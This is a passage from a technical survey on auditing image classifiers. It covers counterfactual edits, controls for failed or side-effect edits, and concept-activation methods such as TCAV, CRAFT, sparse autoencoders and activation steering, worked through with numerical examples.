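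*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models that explain their answers, and it allows for "A or B" rules. A model may recognise a car by its headlights, tyres or windscreen, so removing the headlights need not change the answer. The test accepts an unchanged answer if enough evidence remains, but not a new explanation that still cites the headlights. An ordinary image classifier gives no explanation to check, so its auditor would have to remove the tyres and windscreen too.

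The effect also depends on how common the other concept is. If only 10% of the faces had grey hair, glasses would have an effect of 0.1 under "A and B" and 0.9 under "A or B". Two auditors with different collections of photographs could therefore correctly report very different effects for the same classifier.

### When the edit fails

Now suppose the editor fails on 20% of the faces and returns them unchanged. The classifier gives an unchanged image the same output as before, so each failure adds a zero to the average. The measured effect falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

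An auditor who knew the failure rate could divide 0.4 by 0.8 to recover the true value, but only if the failures were unrelated to the rule. If all the failures occur on faces with grey hair, so that 40% of the edits to those faces fail, the measured effect is 0.3 under "A and B" and still 0.5 under "A or B". Dividing by 0.8 or leaving the failed images out of the average gives 0.375 and 0.625. Both values are wrong because the remaining images are no longer a representative sample.

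GIFT's exact planted rules scored between 24% and 72%, whereas perfect edits would give nearly 100%. Failed edits probably explain most of the gap. Zablocki and colleagues used 100 images from each class, so each score is roughly the average of the success rates for adding and removing the concept. The rules that named a colour scored 62% to 72%, while those that named only a material (metal or rubber) scored 24% to 37%.

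The likely reason is the number of objects. To remove metal objects, the procedure finds them with a detector and paints background over them. A scene can hold up to ten objects made of only two materials, so a scene with one metal object often has several. If the editor misses any of them, the scene still contains metal and the classifier's label should stay the same. Even an editor that removes each object 80% of the time would clear a scene of four metal objects only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But a score of 24% means that the success rates for removal and addition add up to about 48%. Even if every removal failed, about half the additions must have failed too, perhaps because the painted objects didn't look metallic.

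For the classifier that scored 24%, the directed information was 88.9%, so the model that detected metal objects closely matched the classifier on which scenes had them. A failure to recognise metal therefore doesn't explain the 24% score. When a concept nearly determines the label but editing it has little effect, an auditor should look at the edited images before concluding that the concept doesn't matter, because the concept may only correlate with the label or the editor may have changed it poorly.

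Recent editors fail less often, but not rarely enough to ignore. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, a 2026 paper that uses the editor Qwen-Image-3.0 to make training images, reports that 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%) succeeded. If the failed attempts had left their images unchanged and an audit had kept those images, a true effect of 0.5 would have been measured as 0.43.

The measured effects also have sampling error. With 200 images, GIFT's 10.5% effect for glasses has a 95% margin of error of at least four percentage points, which is too wide to rank it with any confidence above the 9.0% effect for wrinkles around the eyes.

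### Changes nobody asked for

A failed edit usually makes a concept's effect look smaller, but an edit with side effects can make a concept appear to have an effect when it has none. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives an example of a side effect from a method that edits photographs by changing a word in a written prompt. When the word "old" was used to age a man, the method added glasses under one description of the original photograph but not under another. Suppose an auditor adds grey hair to 100 faces without glasses, and the editing method also adds glasses to 30 of them. A classifier that uses only glasses could change up to 30 labels, and the auditor would wrongly attribute an effect of up to 0.3 to grey hair.

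If the glasses appear only sometimes, the auditor can discard those images. If the generator always changes the two concepts together, as with an entangled latent coordinate, no images without the unwanted change are left. Yash Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator may draw cars in response to a request for bicycles, because the two occur together in its training images. The risk is greatest when the generator and the classifier were trained on the same photographs, since the auditor then wants to separate the concepts that the generator has learned to combine. Partly for this reason, Spanos and colleagues did not train V-CECE's editor on their driving scenes. However, general-purpose editors also make unrequested changes, such as drawing a man whenever the prompt mentions a tie.

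Spanos and colleagues also point out that Stable Diffusion may paint an artefact, such as a blob that resembles a bus. A person then concludes that buses influence the classifier, but the classifier may be reacting only to the changed pixels. Artefacts also build up over successive edits. Spanos and colleagues therefore expected classifiers to become less confident with each further edit, and most of those in V-CECE did.

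An image can be free of smears and still be unlike anything in the classifier's training set, such as a baby with perfectly drawn reading glasses. The decision rule covers every possible image, including that one, but we can learn little from the output for that image about how the classifier treats the faces in a real age check.

An adversarial change is hardest to spot when it accompanies a meaningful one. A search for counterfactual images tends to find adversarial examples unless it is constrained. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* gives this as a reason for adding a generator, which should limit the search to realistic images. But a realistic image can still contain a faint shift in skin tone that flips the label, while the auditor notices only a new wrinkle next to it.

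### Controls for the edit

No one check catches all of these problems. The table gives seven, with what each can rule out and what it leaves open.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the image without editing it | Effects of the redrawing itself | Problems that come with the edit |
| Make a placebo edit of similar size in the same place | Effects of disturbing that area | Side effects tied to the concept |
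| Confine the edit with a mask | Changes elsewhere in the image | Unwanted changes inside the mask |
| Repeat the test with a second generator | Quirks of one generator | Habits that both share |
| Have people or software check each edit | Failed edits and visible side effects | Changes too faint to notice |
| Try the image on a copy of the classifier | Changes that exploit one set of weights | Real dependences that the copy didn't learn |
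| Compare matched real photographs | All generator artefacts | Other differences between the photographs |

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues show how much redrawing an image can affect the estimate. They returned to their coloured bars, but made 99% of the horizontal bars and only 1% of the vertical ones red, and the classifier now used colour. Because they could recolour the bars directly, they knew the true effect was 0.58. They then estimated it with a VAE that draws an image from a code and a chosen colour. The estimate was 0.59 when the VAE drew both versions of each image, but 0.30 when they compared the real image with a drawn counterpart. When 99% of the horizontal bars and half of the vertical ones were red, the true effect was 0.39. Comparing two drawn images gave 0.44, while comparing a real image with a drawn one gave 0.04, which would have led an auditor to dismiss colour.

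It is therefore better to redraw both versions and compare the redrawings. On coloured handwritten digits, though, the two ways of comparing gave nearly the same answer, and both were close to the truth. The check suggested for StylEx, comparing the original with its unedited redrawing, is worth making here too.

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests using placebo edits. The first adds a concept that should have no effect. They used a dummy feature that appeared at random on half of the digits, and its measured effect was 0.003. The second treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and its measured effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. They note that passing both tests doesn't prove an estimate correct, but failing suggests that it is badly wrong.

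GIFT accidentally ran a placebo of this kind when it tested the effect of rubber objects on a classifier that detected red metal ones. A deliberate placebo should resemble the real edit as closely as possible. To test the effect of a bus, the auditor could paint a patch of the same size and colours but with no recognisable shape. If the label changes as often with the patch as with the bus, the bus is not the reason for the change.

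Masks limit which parts of an image an edit can change. *MaskDiME* recalculates its masks at every step from the classifier's gradients, starting from the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients for age edits and the top 5% for smile edits. An auditor without access to gradients can use an object detector to mark the area instead. Neither kind of mask guarantees that the edit makes the intended change inside it, and a concept like lighting has no specific area to mark.

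Ding and colleagues use a mask to check edits after making them. Their software finds the target object, draws its outline, lines up the original and edited images and counts the pixels that changed. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside. They retry each failed edit once, after which about 20% pass, and exclude the rest. These limits are loose, since an edit could alter more than a quarter of the background and still pass. The pixel count also doesn't show whether the new object is the right one. Excluding failures can bias the sample too, as in the grey hair example.

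They also repeated their test of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a second image editor. The model's consistency score was 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with the other. When they changed the language model that extracted concepts and judged the answers, the scores fell to 0.53 and 0.54. The choice of editor therefore had little effect here compared with the choice of language model. An auditor who uses a language model to check edits should vary that model as well as the editor.

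Agreement between generators is weaker evidence when both comparisons share a flaw. Goyal and colleagues did not know the true effect of blonde hair on a classifier of men and women in CelebA faces, so they used a second generator, StarGAN, as the reference. In the most biased setting, the StarGAN estimate was 0.523. The estimate from their VAE was 0.513 when they compared real photographs with generated ones and 0.585 when both images were generated. The 0.513 is closer to the reference, but the StarGAN estimate also came from comparing real photographs with generated ones, and that method failed on the bars, where they knew the true effect.

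People who check edits make mistakes too, and a placebo can measure how often. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of AI models that score image edits, asks human labellers to compare 180 pairs of images. Each pair shows an edited image and a cosmetically modified copy of it, and the labellers decide whether the modification changed how well the edit fulfils the instruction. In some pairs, the copy has only been re-encoded, with no visible change. The labellers don't know which pairs these are, so their answers show how often people report a difference that isn't there. An auditor could run the same check by mixing unedited redrawings into a batch of edited faces.

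Comparing real photographs with and without a concept requires no generator, but the photographs must be matched in other respects. Goyal and colleagues also computed the difference in output between unedited images with and without a concept. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, this difference was 0.21, even though the classifier ignored colour. In the setting where the true effect was 0.58, the difference was 1.00. Pairs of photographs that show the same person with and without glasses, like those NIST used, remove much of this error.

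### Changes that fool only one network

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that research on counterfactual images has concentrated too much on realistic pictures and small changes. They start instead from requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explanations by expert systems, and adapt three of them:

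- Fidelity: the change is plausible, and the classifier responds to it strongly and not through some local quirk.
- Understandability: only a few features change. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is better than faint changes all over, even if the faint changes are smaller in total.
- Sufficiency: the explanation gives people enough information to act on, which usually means several different counterfactuals for each image.

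A classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, so using a generator doesn't guarantee fidelity by itself. Bender and colleagues therefore count how many of the edits that flip the classifier's prediction also flip that of a copy trained to imitate it. Bender and Morik later did the same for DiDAE.

They compared their own method, SCE, with three others that use gradients, including ACE and DiME. The test classifiers included one for smiles and another trained on faces where a small copyright tag tended to appear with smiles. A third had learned to predict a square's brightness from its background, and a fourth was trained on tissue samples in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

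| Classifier | Method | Labels flipped | Of these, also flipped the copy | Flipped both, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97% |
| | DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91% |
| | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75% |
| Smiling, with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 3% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9% |
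| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53% |

DiME had a flip rate of 88.5% on the faces with tags, but seven out of eight of those flips disappeared on the copy. A high flip rate alone can therefore be badly misleading about whether a method has found anything a person could use. However, SCE did worse than both other methods on the plain smile classifier.

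SCE's results depend on four mechanisms. A diffusion model keeps the images realistic. After each step, the method restores parts of the original image so that few areas change. It takes its gradients from a smoothed imitation of the classifier rather than the classifier itself. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks that change and searches for another. On the squares, removing the diffusion model cut the share of flips that carried over to the copy from 96.1% to 41.4%, and removing the smoothing left a flip rate of only 2%.

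The copy test somewhat favours SCE, because SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. The test can also reject true findings. If the original classifier depends on a faint texture that the copy never learned to use, an image that changes the texture will flip only the original's prediction. That flip still reflects the original's decision rule, even if nobody can name the texture.

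Another measure, which doesn't depend on a copy, is how much the counterfactuals help to correct the classifier. Bender and colleagues gave them to a simulated user, who knew which features should matter and used the images to correct the training data. They then retrained the classifier and measured what share of its errors disappeared on test images without the planted correlation. For the faces with tags, this was 69.6% with SCE, 37.8% with ACE and 3.0% with DiME. A real user wouldn't know the right answer in advance, so the figures are best used to compare methods.

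Blocking changes already found helps when a classifier's rule uses more than one concept. If a classifier labels a face "old" only when it has both glasses and grey hair, removing either one changes the label. A method that stops at the first success might report only the glasses, but blocking that change and continuing the search should also reveal the hair. On a classifier for blond hair, SCE changed the label by darkening the hair and also by altering features associated with men and women, which suggests that the classifier used both.

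### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object on principle to using a generator, because it is itself a network that nobody fully understands, so one black box is used to explain another. It can be hard to tell whether a change in a counterfactual comes from the classifier's decision boundary, from what the generator learned about normal images, or from an accident of the search.

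Their alternative takes pixel values from real images. It first needs a set of reference images that the classifier labels "diseased". For each of these, a tool called ReX covers different parts of the image and resubmits it, to find a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the label. A stricter version, the "complete explanation", also requires that covering those pixels changes the label. Given a new image that the classifier labels "healthy", the method then works as follows:

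1. Find the most similar reference image, comparing pixel by pixel.
2. Collect the pixel values in its explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new image, by default at the centre of the explanation in the reference image. A clinician can choose another place.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and submit the image to the classifier.
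5. If the label stays the same, move the values further. If the image gets too far from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered area and return the image.

The procedure is deterministic and trains no new model. It needs only the classifier's labels, so an outside auditor could use it if they had suitable reference images and permission to make many queries.

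Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. They counted an edit as successful only if it changed the label and kept the image within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images at a distance of 0.48. At these distances, the method beat both a GAN and a diffusion model. On the skin images, the generators succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but they did so by altering much of the picture.

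The GAN's results lend some support to the objection. Its counterfactuals resembled one another far more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one transformation and applied it to every image. An auditor who looked for a common theme in those counterfactuals would mostly have found that transformation. But both generators ran with default settings on small datasets, and the brain scans came from only 110 patients, so the result doesn't show that generators generally do this.

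The comparison also favors the new method because it scores changing the label while staying close to the original image, which the method was built to do. An adversarial attack does that too. Kelly and colleagues did not test their images on a copy of the classifier, so some of the label changes may depend on quirks of one network.

The method can also produce unrealistic images. It copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so it loses the tumour's shape and texture. The new scan receives a patch of altered brightness, with a position and outline chosen by the algorithm. Those choices are easier to inspect than a diffusion model's weights, but they still influence the result. Pixel values that mattered to the classifier in one arrangement may not have the same role in another.

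Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit's images needn't be clinically plausible, because the audit examines the classifier and not the disease. If a small patch that no doctor would call a tumour changes the classifier's diagnosis, the auditor has found a fault. Bender and colleagues similarly consider revealing the right feature more important than image quality.

The patch proves that the classifier will change its answer for that image, even if the edited scan is unrealistic. It doesn't prove that the classifier relies on such patches when it reads ordinary scans, which may never contain them. A realistic edit is better evidence for that claim, provided that the auditor has checked it for side effects.

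The auditor can still use the patch method to decide where to look, and a control would make it more informative. The auditor could fill the same rectangle with values from images that the classifier labels "healthy", keeping the size of the change the same. If the label flips just as often, the classifier is reacting to the disturbance and not to the values taken from diseased tissue.

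## Reading concepts from the classifier's activations

The methods so far change an image and record the classifier's output. An auditor with white-box access can also look for concepts in the classifier's activations. When a photograph passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which define a point in that layer's activation space. If the points for photographs of people with glasses tend to lie to one side of the points for other photographs, the direction towards them may be how the layer represents glasses.

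Reading activations doesn't require generating images, so it avoids the failed edits and artefacts described in the previous section. But a direction that separates the two groups only shows that the layer contains information about glasses. The classifier's output may not depend on that information.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

The best-known method is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether glasses matter for the class "old", an auditor does the following:

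1. Collect photographs that show glasses, and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 examples were enough.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the glasses.
4. For each photograph of class "old", compute whether the score for "old" would rise if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.
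5. Report the share of photographs for which it would rise.

```
v · a(x) + b > 0     for photographs x with the concept, and ≤ 0 for the others

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)
```

Here a(x) stands for the activations, v for the CAV, and h for the rest of the network, from this layer to the score for "old". S(x) is the sensitivity, and computing it requires gradients. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), not its size. A TCAV score of 1.0 therefore means that moving the activations towards glasses would raise the score for "old" for every photograph, but each rise could be negligible.

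Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. Been Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In one network, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with random vectors.

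Been Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks when they roughly knew which concept each one used. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. A network that still did well on pictures without captions must have used the pictures. TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. To make the caption examples, they had shuffled all the other pixels, which separated the captions from the pictures. An auditor can't easily do this with glasses, because photographs of glasses usually include the people wearing them.

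### A concept can be present but unused

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 measures grey hair, coordinate 2 measures glasses, and the score for "old" equals coordinate 1. Glasses therefore don't affect the score, even though the layer represents them perfectly.

Now suppose that the people with glasses in the auditor's examples also tend to have greyer hair. Compared with the random photographs, their average is 0.6 higher on coordinate 1 and 0.8 higher on coordinate 2. If the auditor uses the difference between the averages as the CAV, which is a common shortcut, the result is:

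```
v    = (0.6, 0.8)
∇h   = (1, 0)
S(x) = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6     for every photograph
TCAV = 1.0
```

Glasses get the highest possible score, although changing coordinate 2 would have no effect. Repeating the procedure with new random photographs doesn't help, because every run uses the same photographs of glasses and the CAV keeps pointing partly towards grey hair. The same kind of error could explain Yash Goyal and colleagues' result with coloured bars, where colour had a TCAV score of 1.0 but no effect.

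If glasses and grey hair were unrelated in the examples, the CAV would be close to (0, 1) and the sensitivity close to zero. The TCAV score would still be unreliable. A CAV of (0.01, 1) gives a score of 1.0, and one of (−0.01, 1) gives 0.0. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that more examples don't solve this problem, because the CAV settles down while the sign of a sensitivity near zero stays a coin flip. They replace the count of positive signs with an average of

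```
Φ(α · S(x))
```

where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sensitivity is zero, and α sets how steeply it rises. This makes the scores of neutral concepts more stable. It doesn't correct the CAV of (0.6, 0.8), because a sensitivity of 0.6 may be far enough from zero to give a high score anyway.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that a trained linear classifier can introduce another error by picking up "distractor" signals, which are unrelated to the concept but help to separate the two sets. Suppose bright lighting raises both coordinates equally. Subtracting some of coordinate 1 from coordinate 2 cancels the lighting and separates the sets better, so the CAV might become (−0.6, 0.8). The TCAV score would then be 0.0, wrongly suggesting that glasses make people look younger. The paper's remedy is a "pattern-based" CAV, such as the difference between averages. That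 difference avoids this error, but it also gave us (0.6, 0.8). No formula for the CAV can separate glasses from grey hair if the two always occur together in the examples.

A small model that reads a concept from activations, like the linear classifier in TCAV, is called a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which an auditor should then confirm by intervening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same two reasons for caution: the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, and later layers may never use what it detects. Unlike a plain probe, TCAV also uses the gradient of the output, but as the example shows, that gradient is informative about glasses only if the CAV represents glasses.

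### Dependence on the examples and the layer

Different examples of the same concept can produce noticeably different CAVs. Siwon Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, drew two random sets of images for "stripe", each with 30 images with stripes and 30 without. The cosine similarity of the two resulting CAVs was only 0.73, where 1 means the same direction. Similar disagreements were common among 170 concepts. When they used the two sets of CAVs to rank concepts by importance, the rankings had little in common. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) adds that the CAV depends on randomness in training the linear classifier.

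Collecting more images reduces this variation but not the errors that all the images share. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that CAVs wrongly marked as containing a concept. These images suggested that the CAV for "building" responded to sky and the CAV for "car" responded to roads and buildings. With ten examples, trained and pattern-based CAVs were nearly identical, but with 50 they pointed in different directions. An auditor who compares the two using few examples could therefore mistake their agreement for evidence that both are right.

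The choice of photographs without the concept can also substantially change what a CAV means, as Nicolson and colleagues found in a test on melanoma. Likewise, if the comparison photographs for "glasses" are mostly landscapes, the CAV may represent "face" more than "glasses".

A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the image. If the stripes are on the left in all the examples, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking for this, and checking whether the CAVs of related concepts are related as expected.

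They also recommend testing several layers. They concluded that a CAV from an early layer cannot, in general, have the same effect on the network as a CAV for the same concept from a later layer. Two layers can therefore give different TCAV scores for glasses without either score being wrong. An auditor should report the scores for every layer tested, because testing ten layers and reporting only the highest score would make many concepts look important.

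### ACE: clusters of image segments

TCAV tests concepts that the auditor has already thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, find candidates automatically with a method called ACE. (It is unrelated to the counterfactual method with the same name in earlier sections.)

ACE starts with about 50 photographs of one class. It cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the classifier and records its activations. Segments with similar activations form a cluster, which ACE treats as a concept. The standard clustering method, k-means, chooses the clusters to minimise

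```
Σ_s ‖ a(s) − m(s) ‖²
```

where a(s) is the activations of segment s and m(s) is the average for its cluster. ACE removes segments far from their cluster's average and uses the remaining ones as the examples for TCAV.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception-V3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected. Because this ranking came from TCAV, the correlation problem applies here too.

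But they also tested the concepts by changing images. Removing the top five concepts from photographs made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had classified correctly. They then scattered segments of the top four concepts on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. Basketball jerseys alone seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball". These tests are better evidence of how the network classifies images than the TCAV score, although a collage is very unlike the photographs the network normally receives.

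Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, criticise how ACE prepares its segments. Enlarging a segment changes its proportions, and filling the area around it with a plain colour adds an artificial edge. Both can affect the activations, so a cluster may partly reflect the shape of the cut-outs.

### CRAFT: factors of the activations

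ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster, but a piece of a photograph can show both hair and glasses. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow for mixtures. They cut square crops from images that the classifier assigns to one class, and put their activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per hidden unit. They then approximate A by the product of two smaller tables:

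```
minimise  ½ ‖ A − U Wᵀ ‖²      with every number in U and W at least 0
```

Each column of W is a direction in activation space, which CRAFT treats as a concept. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Because no entry in U or W can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The solution is generally not unique, a problem discussed in the section on what each approach can establish.

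To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and computes the total Sobol index of each concept i:

```
S_i = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except i) ] / Var(Y)
```

Y is the class score. The numerator is the average variation in Y that remains when every multiplier except the one for concept i stays fixed. An unused concept has an index of zero.

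The index also captures combinations that an average effect can hide. Under the rule "exactly one of A and B", A had an average effect of zero, but its Sobol index is 1, the highest possible value, if the multipliers switch each concept fully on or off at random. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether glasses shift the classifier's output towards older or younger.

On more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues found that removing concepts from the activations in order of their Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV score. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain it most strongly and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, which may split the concept into clearer parts.

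In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. An auditor might not have thought to test whether the network associated trousers with shovels.

CRAFT tests only what its factors contain. Anything in A that the product leaves out has already disappeared when the test begins. Grobrügge and colleagues measure this missing part. In the last hidden layer of many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so they can divide it exactly:

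```
w · a  =  w · a₁ + w · a₂ + ... + w · a_n  +  w · a_rest
```

The terms a₁ to a_n are the parts of the activations that belong to the n concepts, and a_rest is everything else. In one of the paper's examples, the concepts had a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of the score came from outside the concepts found. Completeness is useful in an audit report because a list of concepts doesn't show whether they cover 60% of the score or 99%.

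### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero or close to it, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

```
z = σ( W_enc (a − b_pre) + b_enc )
â = W_dec z + b_pre

minimise  ‖ a − â ‖² + λ · (penalty for non-zero values in z)
```

Each number in z is a "feature", and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. The function σ sets many features to zero, and λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. The underlying hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has hidden units, so a single unit responds to several concepts. Allowing thousands of features, with only a few active at once, should separate the concepts.

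*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks with only ten features. This shows that a few features can contain most of the relevant information, but not that an existing classifier uses them.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) comes closer to an audit, because its autoencoder reads the activations of a particular aircraft-type classifier. Several features matched visible parts of aircraft. Sharma tested selected features by suppressing them and by blurring parts of the image, and measured the change in the class scores. Other features still mixed several meanings and located parts of the aircraft only roughly.

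In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual quality measures identify features that people can understand. They tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. In every combination, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, with an R² of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

They then had a language model describe what a feature responds to and use the description to predict the feature's activation on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This correlation was not strongly related to reconstruction accuracy, sparsity, or a separate measure of how similar a feature's images are. The procedure may partly explain the low correlations, because the language model saw only written captions of image patches, which leave out detail. Still,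 an auditor shouldn't take a good reconstruction as evidence that the features are readable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses concepts labelled by people as the reference, which avoids relying on a language model but limits the test to those concepts.

### Naming a direction

A CAV has a name from the start, though the name may be wrong. Researchers have to name the directions found by ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders afterwards, usually by describing what the images that most activate each direction have in common, but those images may share several things.

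In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow this down with generated pairs of images. They moved an image's internal representation both ways along the direction and used a diffusion model to generate a picture from each result. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in the concept. A vision-language model then proposed a name for the concept based on the pairs. To test the name, a vision-language model used it to sort new images into those that activate the direction and those that don't. The table gives the F1 score for this sorting. Random guessing scores about 50%.

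| Images shown for comparison | Synthetic faces, GPT-4.1 | Synthetic faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue samples, GPT-4.1 | Satellite images, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images without the concept | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

The generated pairs gave the best names only for faces and only with GPT-4.1. Meissen and colleagues suggest that pairs suit concepts a generator can add or remove locally, such as glasses or hats. Removing "open water" from a satellite image means replacing most of the image, and it isn't clear what should take its place.

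They also tested directions whose correct names they knew. The correct names scored 88.2% and the names from generated pairs scored 87.5%, so the procedure works well when a direction matches a familiar attribute. The much lower scores for unlabelled directions may mean that many of those directions have no short, accurate description.

Naming a direction from only the images that activate it most strongly can also mislead. One direction for pale staining in tissue samples responded most to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. On tissue and satellite images, names improved when the vision-language model was also given images that activated the direction less strongly.

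### Testing use by changing the activations

To find out whether a classifier uses a direction, an auditor can change the activations and let the rest of the network run. Ablation removes the direction, and steering adds more of it:

```
ablation:   a' = a − (a · v) v
steering:   a' = a + s · v
```

Here v has length 1 and s is the strength. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies steering to models that describe images in words. It takes the difference between the average activations for two classes, adds it to the activations for an image of one class, and checks whether the model then describes the other class.

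In the two-coordinate example, a face with activations (1, 1) has a score of 1. Ablating the true direction of glasses, (0, 1), gives (1, 0) and leaves the score at 1, which correctly shows that the classifier ignores glasses. Ablating the fitted CAV, (0.6, 0.8), gives (0.16, −0.12), and the score falls to 0.16. An auditor would see this large effect and attribute it to glasses. Ablation can show that the classifier uses a direction, but not that the direction represents the concept it is named after. The auditor would also need examples in which grey hair is equally common with and without glasses.

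Steering can also produce activations that no real image would, such as the value of −0.12. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so later layers never receive a negative number in normal use, and their response to one may have little to do with how they respond to photographs. Strong steering can also push values far above any that occur naturally. Even when each value is normal on its own, the combination may be one that no real image produces. A realistic drawing of a baby with reading glasses poses the same difficulty, but with activations the auditor has no picture to inspect.

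Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, limit the change by searching for new activations a' that minimise

```
λ · L( q(a'), c' ) + d(a, a')
```

where q is a probe, c' is the desired value of the concept, L is the probe's error and d is the distance from the original activations. The aim was to let a doctor correct a chest X-ray classifier by entering findings. For an auditor, the distance term helps to prevent extreme values, but a nearby point can still be one that no image produces. The search may also find a change that satisfies the probe without altering anything the later layers use.

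Laguna and colleagues also retrained classifiers to respond more strongly to such changes, and intervening on the retrained classifiers worked considerably better than intervening on the originals. Retraining may help a doctor, but an auditor can't use it because it replaces the classifier under study.

As a precaution, the auditor can keep the strength within the range that real photographs produce, or copy the value of a · v from a real photograph without glasses. The auditor can also move the activations the same distance in random directions as a control. A lack of effect doesn't rule out that the classifier uses glasses if the layer also represents them along a second direction that the auditor left unchanged.

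### Changing an embedding without drawing an image

Two methods combine activation changes with concepts written in words. They use models such as CLIP, which place images and text in a shared space, so a phrase can define a direction without example images.

CounTEX, the method of Siwon Kim and colleagues, subtracts the embedding of "a photo of object" from that of a phrase with the concept added, such as "a photo of striped object". The difference is the direction v_c for stripes. Two small networks translate between the classifier's activations and CLIP's space: p translates into CLIP's space and q translates back. CounTEX then looks for weights w_c that change the predicted class:

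```
new output = h( q( p(a) + Σ_c w_c · v_c ) )
```

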